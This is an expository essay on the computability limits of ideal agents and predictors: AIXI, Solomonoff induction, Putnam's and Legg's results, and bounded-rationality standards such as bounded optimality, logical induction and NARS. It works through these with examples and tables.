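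AIXI has to choose actions as well as make predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's actions. A computable environment could then run the same program, give no reward while the agent follows it, and give a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. Suppose this environment has a weight of 1/1000 in the prior. AIXI learns to forecast its own rewards, so it eventually expects less than 1/1000 from following the program. Deviating is worth at least 1/1000, because this environment has at least that much weight. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

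Leike and Hutter also conclude that AIXI is not even limit computable. Their proof covers AIXI's original definition with an infinite horizon, and only for certain universal Turing machines. They avoid the two obstacles to limit computability by changing the ideal slightly.

One obstacle is ties. If two actions have the same value, a program's estimates of them get closer and closer, and its guess at the better one may keep switching forever. No finite amount of computing can show that the values are equal rather than a billionth apart. The remedy is to accept any action whose value is within some margin ε of the best. This sacrifices very little reward, but it makes the agent's actions harder to predict. With a margin of 0.01, the agent may take an action worth 0.731 or one worth 0.735, so someone who knew both values exactly would still not know which it will take.

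The other obstacle is that an environment may end. The original definition counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose act A gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while act B gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment then continues forever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses B. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the revised AIXI chooses A. With both changes, AIXI is limit computable on any universal Turing machine.

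At least one performance guarantee still holds for a limit-computable agent. BayesExp, which adds phases of exploration to AIXI, relies on optimal policies that are generally not limit computable, but Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version with the same long-run guarantee.

### The missing signal to stop

A limit-computable agent has what programmers call an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point to get its current answer. That answer is close to the right one if the algorithm has run for long enough, but nothing in the program indicates whether it has.

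Suppose a robot has one second to decide whether to turn left or right. After one second its program's best guess is "right", but after an hour it would settle permanently on "left". A theorist who somehow knew what the ideal prescribes would predict a left turn and be wrong. To predict that the robot will turn right, she would in general have to run the program herself or do an equivalent calculation.

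A better stopping rule doesn't solve this. The robot could wait until its guess has stayed the same for a million steps, or take more time over important decisions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if a program can follow the stopping rule, the rule and the approximation together form an ordinary computable predictor, and no computable predictor is universal. If no program can follow the rule, no machine could ever have reached the ideal. Leike and Hutter had proposed limit computability as the minimum for an ideal that could guide practical research. Sterkenburg's argument implies that an ideal can meet this minimum and still lose its main guarantee when a designer builds it into a machine that has to act.

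### Putnam's argument

The proof that no computable predictor is universal goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise inductive reasoning. Putnam thought such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern and make predictions that people can compute. He showed that no method can meet both requirements.

His construction takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it. At each step, it computes the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and chooses the bit with the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never assigns the correct next bit a probability above one half.

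Laplace's rule is a simple case. After $n$ bits, it gives the next bit a probability of being 1 of

$$\frac{\text{number of ones}+1}{n+2}.$$

If we choose 0 whenever there is a tie, the construction runs as follows:

| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Next bit in the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
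| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule simply alternates between one and zero. The pattern is obvious after a few bits, but the rule only counts ones and zeros, so after a million bits it still gives each outcome a probability of about one half. It gives the first twenty bits a joint probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, and the joint probability falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer. The exact Solomonoff predictor learns the sequence with at most 20 wrong predictions if a 20-bit program generates it.

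A designer could add alternation to the predictor's hypotheses, but a different sequence would then defeat the new predictor. Suppose it gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis that the sequence is 0101 and so on. It predicts a 0 first, so the construction begins with a 1. This refutes the new hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. The full sequence begins 10010101 and alternates from the third bit on. The designer can add this sequence too, and the next one, but each new predictor will also have a sequence that defeats it.

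Solomonoff's prior also includes programs that may stop producing output, and Putnam's construction doesn't work on the prior itself. But Sterkenburg shows that the same problem arises for the predictions. If a program could approach each predicted probability from below, someone could use it to build a computable sequence on which the predictor keeps failing. The sequence consists of 1s until the calculation shows that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half. The next term is then a 0, followed by more 1s until the probability is again shown to exceed one half, and so on for ever. The predictor would favour the wrong term infinitely often, although it should learn every computable sequence.

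Putnam's construction depends on the program being predictable. Anyone who can run the program can calculate what it will predict and do the opposite, just as an opponent who knew the moves of Shannon's chess machine could keep beating it. This poses little risk to a program that forecasts the weather or the motion of planets, since neither adapts to defeat a forecast. The risk is greater for a trading program when a competitor has a copy of its code.

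### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction have standard answers to its two best-known problems, its dependence on a programming language and its incomputability. Neth uses Putnam's result to argue that they can't give both answers at once:

1. Different universal Turing machines give different priors. The standard answer is that this doesn't matter in the long run, because the priors almost surely converge on the same predictions as data come in.
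2. Nobody can compute any of these priors. The standard answer is to use a computable approximation.
3. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
4. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences. The convergence theorem requires them to agree about which events have probability zero, so it no longer applies.
5. A defender who relies on convergence therefore has a method that no machine can use, and one who relies on approximation has lost the guarantee that the choice of language will stop mattering.

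The theorem applies to the exact priors because each universal Turing machine can simulate the others with a program of fixed length. If this program is 10 bits long, one prior gives any sequence at least about a thousandth of the probability the other gives it, so neither can give zero probability to a sequence that the other allows. This bound can fail after a cut-off.

The disagreement can then last for ever. Suppose two programs observe a sequence of alternating bits. One uses Laplace's rule, and the other gives some weight to the hypothesis that the bits alternate. The second program gradually becomes almost certain of every next bit, while the first keeps treating each bit as a coin toss. The second also gives a probability approaching 1 to the sequence alternating for ever, and the first gives this a probability of 0. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if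 two priors disagree on which events have probability zero, at least one of them must give a positive probability to the same evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement.

This can happen even when two designers use the same programming language and start from the same Solomonoff prior, if one shortens the prior by limiting the length of programs and the other by limiting their running time. The cut-off that changed the agent's choice between A and B in the two-hypothesis example was a small case of this. Anyone who wants to predict such a system in the long run has to know where its designers cut off the prior.

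Neth considers the reply that we could ensure convergence by accepting only approximations that agree about which events are impossible. But each approximation rules out some computable sequences, so they would all have to rule out the same ones in advance. Solomonoff's prior was supposed to be attractive because it didn't need such assumptions.

Another reply is that an agent's real probabilities are Solomonoff's and the program is only a tool for approximating them, much as a pocket calculator gives a rounded value of π. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have an incomputable prior, because such an agent could seemingly represent and act on only a computable one. His doubt is especially reasonable for someone trying to predict the agent, because the machine does what the program outputs, even when a different action would be best under the "real" prior.

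Neth thinks his argument is no threat to subjective Bayesians, who never expected everyone to end up agreeing. They regard a prior as a statement of someone's assumptions, and different assumptions can lead to lasting disagreement. This attitude is also workable for a designer, who can state which patterns her program can learn and test whether the world contains others. But her predictions then come from those particular assumptions and not from the universal ideal.

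Sterkenburg goes further and argues that calling a program an approximation of Solomonoff induction tells us nothing about it. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal Turing machine and choose limits within which it runs only that predictor. By this standard, Laplace's rule is an approximation too. He grants that for a fixed machine, larger limits give better approximations, in the sense that the approximations approach the original definition as the limits grow. But the theory doesn't show which machine to choose, or which approximation will do better after a thousand observations. He thinks designers would do better to study the assumptions behind their own learning methods.

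### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg shows that, in a precise sense, no computable method can be a less powerful but equally simple substitute for Solomonoff's one-line definition. He considers predictors that output a single bit at each step, with no limit on time, memory or data, and he counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it.

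For every predictor, there is a sequence it gets wrong at every step. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to reverse its output. If the predictor has 500 bits and the instruction has 20, the sequence has a program of at most 520 bits, so the predictor can't learn all sequences with programs of up to 1,000 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits needs about $n$ bits itself.

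The theorem is about learning every sequence up to some level of complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complicated sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, even if it begins with a million random bits.

Predictors with this power do exist. Legg describes one that runs all programs of up to $n$ bits and predicts with one that agrees with the data. Its code has to contain the number of these programs that produce output forever, because that number sets how many programs it waits for. For $n=1{,}000$, the number takes about 1,021 bits to store. No general procedure can calculate it, and the predictor can't learn it from the sequence.

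Legg also proves that beyond some level of complexity, mathematicians can't prove of any particular predictor that it has this power. Suppose they could, for sequences of up to 10,000 bits. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one, and print the predictor it was about. The program would need little more than the rules of the proof system and the number 10,000, so it might be far shorter than 10,000 bits. It would then be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the earlier theorem that such a predictor has no description much shorter than 10,000 bits. Legg estimates that for reasonable proof systems the limit is around 1,000 bits, and he concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

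This problem is less serious than it seems for designers who want to prove that a general learner will learn whatever it meets, because the sequences responsible are practically impossible to compute. Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, needs fewer than $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th bit. For the hundredth bit, that allows about $10^{30}$ steps, so any sequence that a person or machine is likely to generate qualifies.

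The predictor needs a great deal of time to do this. After 50 bits, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for $2^{51}$ steps each, about $5\times10^{30}$ steps in total. A machine that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would take around 160,000 years to predict the next bit. Limiting the predictor's time brings back the original problem, because Legg's argument applies to computing time as well as to program length. If a predictor takes one second per bit, another machine of the same speed needs not much more than one second per bit to generate a sequence that defeats it. The remaining guarantee is therefore useful against a world much slower than the predictor, but not against other machines like it.

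### What the approximations cost

Hutter's AIXItl is an attempt to build the best agent that fits within fixed limits. Yudkowsky's description of it, as AIXI with a cut-off on its hypotheses, fits a simpler design that Hutter considers first. He calls that design practically useless for chess, because his result only guarantees that it will beat players that search the game tree by brute force, and they play very poorly. AIXItl instead limits the policies that the agent may follow:

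1. It searches all possible proofs up to a certain length for ones showing that some policy never overrates itself. Each policy must output an action together with an estimate of the reward it will earn, and the proof must show that the estimate is never higher than the reward expected under AIXI's prior.
2. It keeps only policies with programs of at most $l$ bits.
3. In every cycle, it runs all these policies for at most $t$ steps each and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

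Hutter proves that no policy within these limits can justify a higher estimate than AIXItl does. AIXItl disregards a good policy if it can't justify its choices in this form, or if its shortest proof is very long.

Each cycle takes time of the order $t\cdot2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, about the length of twelve typed characters, this is $1.3\times10^{30}$ times $t$. Even if each policy needed only a microsecond, one action would take about $4\times10^{16}$ years, nearly three million times the age of the universe. The initial search for proofs would typically take much longer still, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

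Someone could still rely on AIXItl never to overestimate the reward its chosen policy can expect, whichever policy is in charge in a given cycle. But the expectation is relative to AIXI's prior, so a dogmatic prior can lead the agent to follow the dogma even when the estimates are not too high. The actions are no easier to predict than before, since a different policy may take over in each cycle. Hutter compares this to taking over a game of chess that someone else has begun.

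Much of the computational difficulty comes from considering so many hypotheses, but a reasoner with a single known model can also face intractable problems. Leike and Hutter list results about agents that know exactly how their environment works but can't see its full state, like a card player who knows the rules and the odds but not the other players' hands. When such an agent plans over an infinite future, no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists that would achieve a given level of reward.

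Even updating beliefs is hard. Engineers often represent a system's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each variable depends on others. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference in these networks is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems, including many in scheduling and logic, that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. The result holds even if the computed probability may be off by almost 0.5.

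A small construction shows how a rough estimate can be so difficult. Suppose a network contains 100 coins, a complicated logic puzzle about how they landed, and a switch that is on or off with equal probability. The network also contains ten spare coins. A light comes on in only two cases:

- The switch is on and the 100 coins solve the puzzle, however the spare coins landed.
- The switch is off and all 110 coins landed tails.

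We see that the light is on and want to know the probability that the switch is on. If the puzzle has no solution, the probability is 0. If it has at least one, there are at least 1,024 equally likely ways for the light to come on with the switch on, and one with it off, so the probability is at least 1024/1025. We could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution from any estimate with an error of less than 0.49. A program that always made such estimates quickly could solve all these puzzles quickly.

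Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximation doesn't by itself make Bayesian theories of the mind realistic. Such a theory also has to explain which features of everyday problems make them manageable. Many networks have helpful features. If the variables form a simple chain, for example, a program can update them all quickly and exactly. Bayesian programs can therefore be fast and accurate on some problems, but a designer who promises accurate updating has to specify which ones.

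### When closer to the ideal is worse

So far, the problem has been that machines can't get close enough to the ideal. Designers also tend to assume that each step towards it is an improvement, which isn't always true.

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Dana Nau found a class of artificial games in which searching further ahead led to worse moves, unless the search reached the end of the game. He called this pathology. It is surprising because searching to the end gives perfect play, so a deeper search would seem to approximate it better.

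A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every position offers two moves, and a program's quick judgement of whether a position is won or lost is correct 90% of the time. Suppose also that the true values of neighbouring positions are unrelated, and that 62% of positions are won for the player to move, which is the proportion that stays the same at every depth. A search must combine several judgements, and a single mistake can make its result wrong. For example, if both moves lose, misjudging either one makes the position look like a win.

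| Moves searched ahead | Chance of misjudging the position if neighbouring values are unrelated | Chance if neighbouring positions always favour the same player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 2.8% |

The last column is for a game in which both players are equally likely to be winning, and whoever is winning will still be winning two moves later, whatever either side does. A deeper search helps there because the extra judgements are all evidence about the same fact. Real chess is much closer to this, since a player who is a queen ahead usually stays ahead for several moves, and chess programs generally play better when they search deeper. So whether a deeper partial search helps depends on the game and on the program's errors, neither of which is part of the definition of perfect play.

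Something similar is true of beliefs. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel studied agents whose probabilities are incoherent, meaning they break the laws of probability. They found that some ways of reducing incoherence guarantee more accurate beliefs, for suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy, while others don't.

The bettor who gives each of two horses a 0.6 chance of winning illustrates this. One way to measure his incoherence is by the amount he is certain to lose if he buys a ticket on each horse at the price he thinks fair, where the winning ticket pays one dollar. We can measure his inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each of his probabilities and the truth (1 for the winner, 0 for the loser) and adding the results.

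| Probabilities for the two horses | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if the first horse wins | Inaccuracy if the second horse wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 20 cents | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.45 and 0.60 | 5 cents | 0.663 | 0.363 |

If he lowers both probabilities equally, he becomes more accurate whichever horse wins. If he lowers only the first, he reduces his certain loss further, but his beliefs become much less accurate if the first horse wins. So showing that a program's probabilities have become more coherent does not show that they have become more accurate.

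## Standards of rationality defined for limited machines

Some researchers have tried to define rationality so that a real machine could have it. Russell and Subramanian define it for whole programs, a group at MIRI for beliefs about mathematics, and Pei Wang for a reasoner that is always short of knowledge and time. All three definitions start from the fact that thinking uses resources, but they differ on what a limited machine should optimize.

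### From the best action to the best program

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and other resources it uses to deliberate. He called this type II rationality, and called perfect rationality type I. An agent can do this by treating each computation as an action with an expected benefit. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) calls this benefit the value of computation, and calls reasoning about which computations to perform metareasoning.

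Suppose a program has found a delivery route that costs $100, and another second of searching costs 50 cents. If there is a one in five chance that the search will find a route costing $96, the search saves 80 cents on average, so the program should continue. If the chance is one in ten, the search saves only 40 cents on average, so the program should stop. But the program also has to estimate the chance, which takes time.

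In chess, Good's own example, the program has to choose which positions to examine before its time runs out. The ideal choice is the set of positions that leads to the best move, but finding that set may be harder than finding a good move. Russell and Subramanian think this is a serious problem for type II rationality, so they compare whole programs instead of single decisions. A designer can do the difficult work in advance, and the resulting program may follow a simple rule about when to stop.

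| Standard | What has to be the best possible | Difficulty for a real machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect rationality | Every action, at the moment it is due | Choosing an action takes time |
| Calculative rationality | The answer the program eventually gives | The answer may come far too late |
| Metalevel (type II) rationality | The computations and the action in each decision | Choosing the computations takes time as well |
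| Bounded optimality | The program as a whole | The designer may be unable to find the program |

Formally, let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments with a probability for each. If $V$ is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs a program $l$, a bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

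A perfectly rational agent follows the best possible rule for turning observations into actions, even if no program could carry out that rule in time. Bounded optimality only requires the best program that a given machine can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score in chess tournaments against a given group of opponents. A bounded-optimal chess program therefore exists for that computer, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

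The utility function in this definition belongs to the designer. The program need not contain it, or even reason about goals, as long as it does well. This matters for the argument that people can predict a principled design, because Yudkowsky wanted designers to be able to find the system's goal written in it. Russell and Subramanian also agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Dennett's example was a philosophy department's procedure for admitting PhD students.

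An observer who ignores a machine's limits can also predict its behaviour wrongly. If two unlimited players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, their equilibrium is to defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that almost full cooperation can be an equilibrium if both players are simple machines with too little memory for the length of the game.

### An optimal mail sorter

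Russell and Subramanian prove that some programs are bounded optimal for a simplified machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. The machine has several reading procedures, each with a fixed running time and a fixed chance of choosing the right bin. A program is a list of these procedures to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the result from the most accurate procedure it has completed.

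If the machine always has the same amount of time, the best program is the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but an answer loses value with every second, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the value lost while it runs. A list of procedures can be better when letters arrive at random times, because a quick procedure provides an answer in case the next letter comes early.

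In one example, the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. The following table gives the value of four programs, and what each would achieve if the letters arrived at fixed intervals instead.

| Program | Random arrival within 10 seconds | Always 4 seconds | Always 6 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
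| 2-second procedure | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7-second procedure | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-second, then 5-second procedure | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Russell and Subramanian give the last program as a bounded-optimal one, but the 5-second procedure alone does just as well. Someone who knows only that the sorter is bounded optimal can predict its average success, 0.25, but not whether it will have an answer after three seconds. The proof of optimality covers only the arrival times the designer assumed. If the letters start to arrive every four seconds, one of these optimal programs gets a fifth of them right and the other gets none.

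Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks, the slower ones being more accurate. The real sorting machine that inspired the example used a single network. In the simulation, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive rate, around six letters a minute, with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew when arrival times varied more. Two rules of thumb for choosing a network did worse. Choosing the one that would finish in time for 90% of letters worked poorly when letters came every three seconds or faster, and choosing the one that would finish in time for half of them did far worse than the best single network when letters came more than five seconds apart.

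The designer doesn't have to know the procedures' qualities in advance. Suppose a learning method finds procedures within 0.01 of the best ones for their running times, and estimates their qualities to within 0.005. Russell and Subramanian prove that the program built from them will, with high probability, fall short of the optimum by at most $0.01+2\times0.005=0.02$. Nobody can predict AIXI's performance in an arbitrary environment with a known margin of error like this. However, the result holds only if future letters resemble the ones in training. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent's own learning may change the situations it meets later, and that researchers then knew little about learning in such cases.

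### Allowing for a faster machine

Exact bounded optimality may be too strict for larger programs, since a tiny change to the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is a fixed factor $k$ such that, on a machine $k$ times faster, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The comparison is between worst-case performances and must hold at every level of complexity beyond some point. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors in running time when they judge sorting algorithms.

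This extra speed makes it possible to build a program without knowing how much time it will have:

1. Find a good program for a deadline of 1 second, another for 2 seconds, another for 4, and so on, doubling each time.
2. Run them one after another, and keep the best answer so far.
3. Stop when a signal announces the deadline, or when the answer reaches a quality set in advance.

If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, the program for 8 seconds does at least as well as any program for 5. Running the programs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds takes at most 15 seconds, or 3.75 on a machine four times faster, so the answer arrives in time. The total running time is always less than four times the actual deadline, so a speedup of 4 is enough if each program is optimal for its own deadline. If the programs are only asymptotically optimal, the required speedup is 4 times the largest that any of them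 needs.

In the three-procedure example, the combined program on the faster machine has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the optimal list has an answer of quality 0.2 after two seconds and never exceeds 0.5. So a designer can predict that the combined program will do at least as well as the list, whatever the deadline. She still needs good programs for the individual deadlines, and these are hard to find outside simple cases.

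Hüllermeier and colleagues apply these ideas to automated machine learning, where a program chooses a learning method for a dataset. It can train only a few candidates in the time available, so it has to decide which to try. One tool, ML-Plan, also decides when to stop looking for new candidates and retest the most promising ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues suspect that no existing tool makes such decisions in a provably optimal way.

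### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

A limited machine also needs beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished. Probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains with an example about π. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is then a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including $1+1=2$. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of $1+1=2$, even if calculating the digit would take it a year.

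The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has worked out a mathematical fact can make money from anyone who hasn't, so avoiding every Dutch book would require knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the reasoner be safe from bookmakers who also have limited computing time.

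"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of one half. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proven statements, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that computes its strategy in polynomial time can exploit the market. Polynomial time means that the computing time for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

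About a tenth of the digits of π are sevens. Suppose the price of "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents as $n$ grew. A trader who sold one share in each statement would receive 15 cents per share and pay out 10 on average, making about $50 on a thousand digits. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is some efficient way to predict the digits. Every price must also eventually settle, because if one kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

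Traders' orders must change continuously with the price. Otherwise, a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. A trader should buy below 50 cents, where the statement is true, and sell at 50 cents or above, where it is false. If the trader's orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

The algorithm is also based on this. Each day the program combines the strategies of a list of traders into a single "supertrader", and sets prices at which the supertrader makes essentially no trades. The list grows over time, so every efficient trader is eventually on it.

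The criterion implies that the prices a logical inductor settles on obey the laws of probability, and that it never becomes permanently certain of a statement its axioms cannot prove. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones, which is a probabilistic way around the problem that Löb's theorem creates for agents that rely on proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, also shows that the inductor's final probabilities for a sequence of bits are at least a fixed fraction of Solomonoff's. This doesn't contradict Putnam's argument, because the program approaches these probabilities over time rather than having them on any particular day.

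No algorithm can have every property one might want. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can have beliefs that become consistent and also always become certain of a general claim about numbers once it has checked every case. If Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, were true but unprovable from the axioms, a logical inductor would never settle on a probability of 1 for it.

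The theory's main weakness for predicting a machine's beliefs is that its criterion sets no time by which these results must take effect. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days makes no difference to whether a market meets the criterion. A logical inductor could therefore give every statement a probability of one half for the first million days. Their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it learns, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

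*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies two further gaps. The theory does not yet set an upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources can do, and it gives no useful estimate of the computation a particular task will take. The missing upper limit is a particular problem for safety. A designer may know that a logical inductor will eventually learn to predict some pattern, such as the output of a password generator, but she can't use the theory to rule out that it already can.

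### Choosing whose advice to follow

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that faces a series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, then receives the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given. The agent has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it.

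Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed, on average, the rewards it gets. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must have tested the hypothesis's recommendations and found that the rewards fall further and further short of the predictions.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either 0.6 or a reward equal to some distant binary digit of π. A perfect Bayesian would calculate the digit. The limited agent has to consider the hypothesis that taking the 0.6 earns 0.6. This is always true, so the agent can't go on estimating its reward at less than 0.6, and since it mustn't overestimate, it has to earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can only do this by taking the 0.6 in almost every round.

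Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. The hypothesis with the highest bid determines the agent's action, pays its bid, and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it promises or more than it owns. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for betting that the digit is a 1 loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that it can bid again later.

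In their example of a suitable allowance, the $i$th hypothesis on the list receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Over the first million rounds, the allowances for all hypotheses total about 24. The agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowance, so it overestimates by at most 0.000024 a round on average over those rounds. A designer can therefore rely on this bound after a known number of rounds, not only in the limit.

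Learning to choose well can take far longer. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always correctly promises 0.5, the thousandth correctly promises 0.6, and no other hypothesis recommends the better option. The thousandth can't win an auction until its accumulated allowance reaches 0.5, which takes about $10^{217{,}000}$ rounds. Until then the agent receives 0.5. The order of the list therefore acts largely as a prior, and someone predicting the agent would have to know it.

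The theory covers decisions for which the ideal gives no consistent answer. In one example, an agent chooses between an option that pays 0.5 and another that pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows which option it will take should take the other one. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5 in almost every round, because the other option never pays when the agent tries it.

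The predictions are weaker when two such agents play against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who defects gets at least 1 whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each agent will average at least 1 in the long run, but also that such agents can converge to nearly any pattern of play that gives both more than 1. Two of them might cooperate in almost every round or in only one round out of a hundred. An observer can therefore predict a minimum average score but not whether the agents will cooperate.

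These results concern how often the agent does something over an unlimited number of rounds. Mistakes in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would have a long-run frequency of zero. The agent must also make some mistakes, because it can reject a hypothesis that keeps promising high rewards only by repeatedly taking the actions it recommends. If a false hypothesis keeps promising a reward of 1 for an action that destroys a factory, the theory does not stop the agent from taking that action.

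Oesterheld and colleagues compare their theory with bounded optimality. They can give a general method for building their agents, while a bounded-optimal program is usually hard to find. But their agents only have to behave sensibly in the limit, whereas Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter is optimal from the first letter.

### Wang's relative rationality

Wang thinks that even these standards assume too much. Under his assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), a machine has a fixed capacity, and new tasks can arrive at any moment and be about anything. So nobody can list the possible environments in advance, which a designer must do to prove that a program is bounded optimal. By his standard of relative rationality, a system is rational if it gives the best answer it can find with the knowledge and time it has.

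Wang's own program is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. It attaches two numbers to each belief. If $w$ is the total amount of evidence for and against the belief, and $w^+$ is the part in favour, then

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{w^+}{w},\qquad \text{confidence}=\frac{w}{w+k}.$$

The constant $k$ determines how much evidence the system needs to reach a given level of confidence. Suppose NARS has observed four swans, three of them white, and $k=1$. Its belief that swans are white has a frequency of $3/4=0.75$ and a confidence of $4/5=0.8$. If it had observed 4,000 swans, 3,000 of them white, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would be 0.99975. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief.

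These numbers also limit how much the next observation can change the frequency. After one more swan, the frequency will be 0.8 if the swan is white and 0.6 if it isn't. The difference, 0.2, equals one minus the confidence.

Wang denies that NARS is an approximation of a Bayesian reasoner. A Bayesian begins with a probability for every hypothesis it might consider, but a system that may face any kind of task doesn't start with a list of them. A single probability also doesn't show whether it is based on observations of four swans or 4,000, and the system must take this into account when it combines beliefs from different sources. NARS rarely has time to use all its knowledge, so it bases its answers on the beliefs it has managed to consider. Wang thinks it should not be judged by the answer it would give with unlimited time.

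A Bayesian can reply that all this is possible with ordinary probabilities. Someone who is unsure what proportion of swans are white can give a probability to each possible proportion, and this distribution becomes narrower as evidence comes in. The arithmetic supports the Bayesian here. When NARS has to make a decision, it combines the two numbers into an expectation:

$$\text{confidence}\times\left(\text{frequency}-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12=\frac{w^++k/2}{w+k}.$$

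For three white swans out of four, this is $3.5/5=0.7$. A Bayesian with a suitable beta prior over the proportions, a standard choice for such problems, also predicts 0.7. With $k=2$ the formula becomes Laplace's rule. So in simple counting problems, Wang's choice of $k$ is equivalent to choosing a prior.

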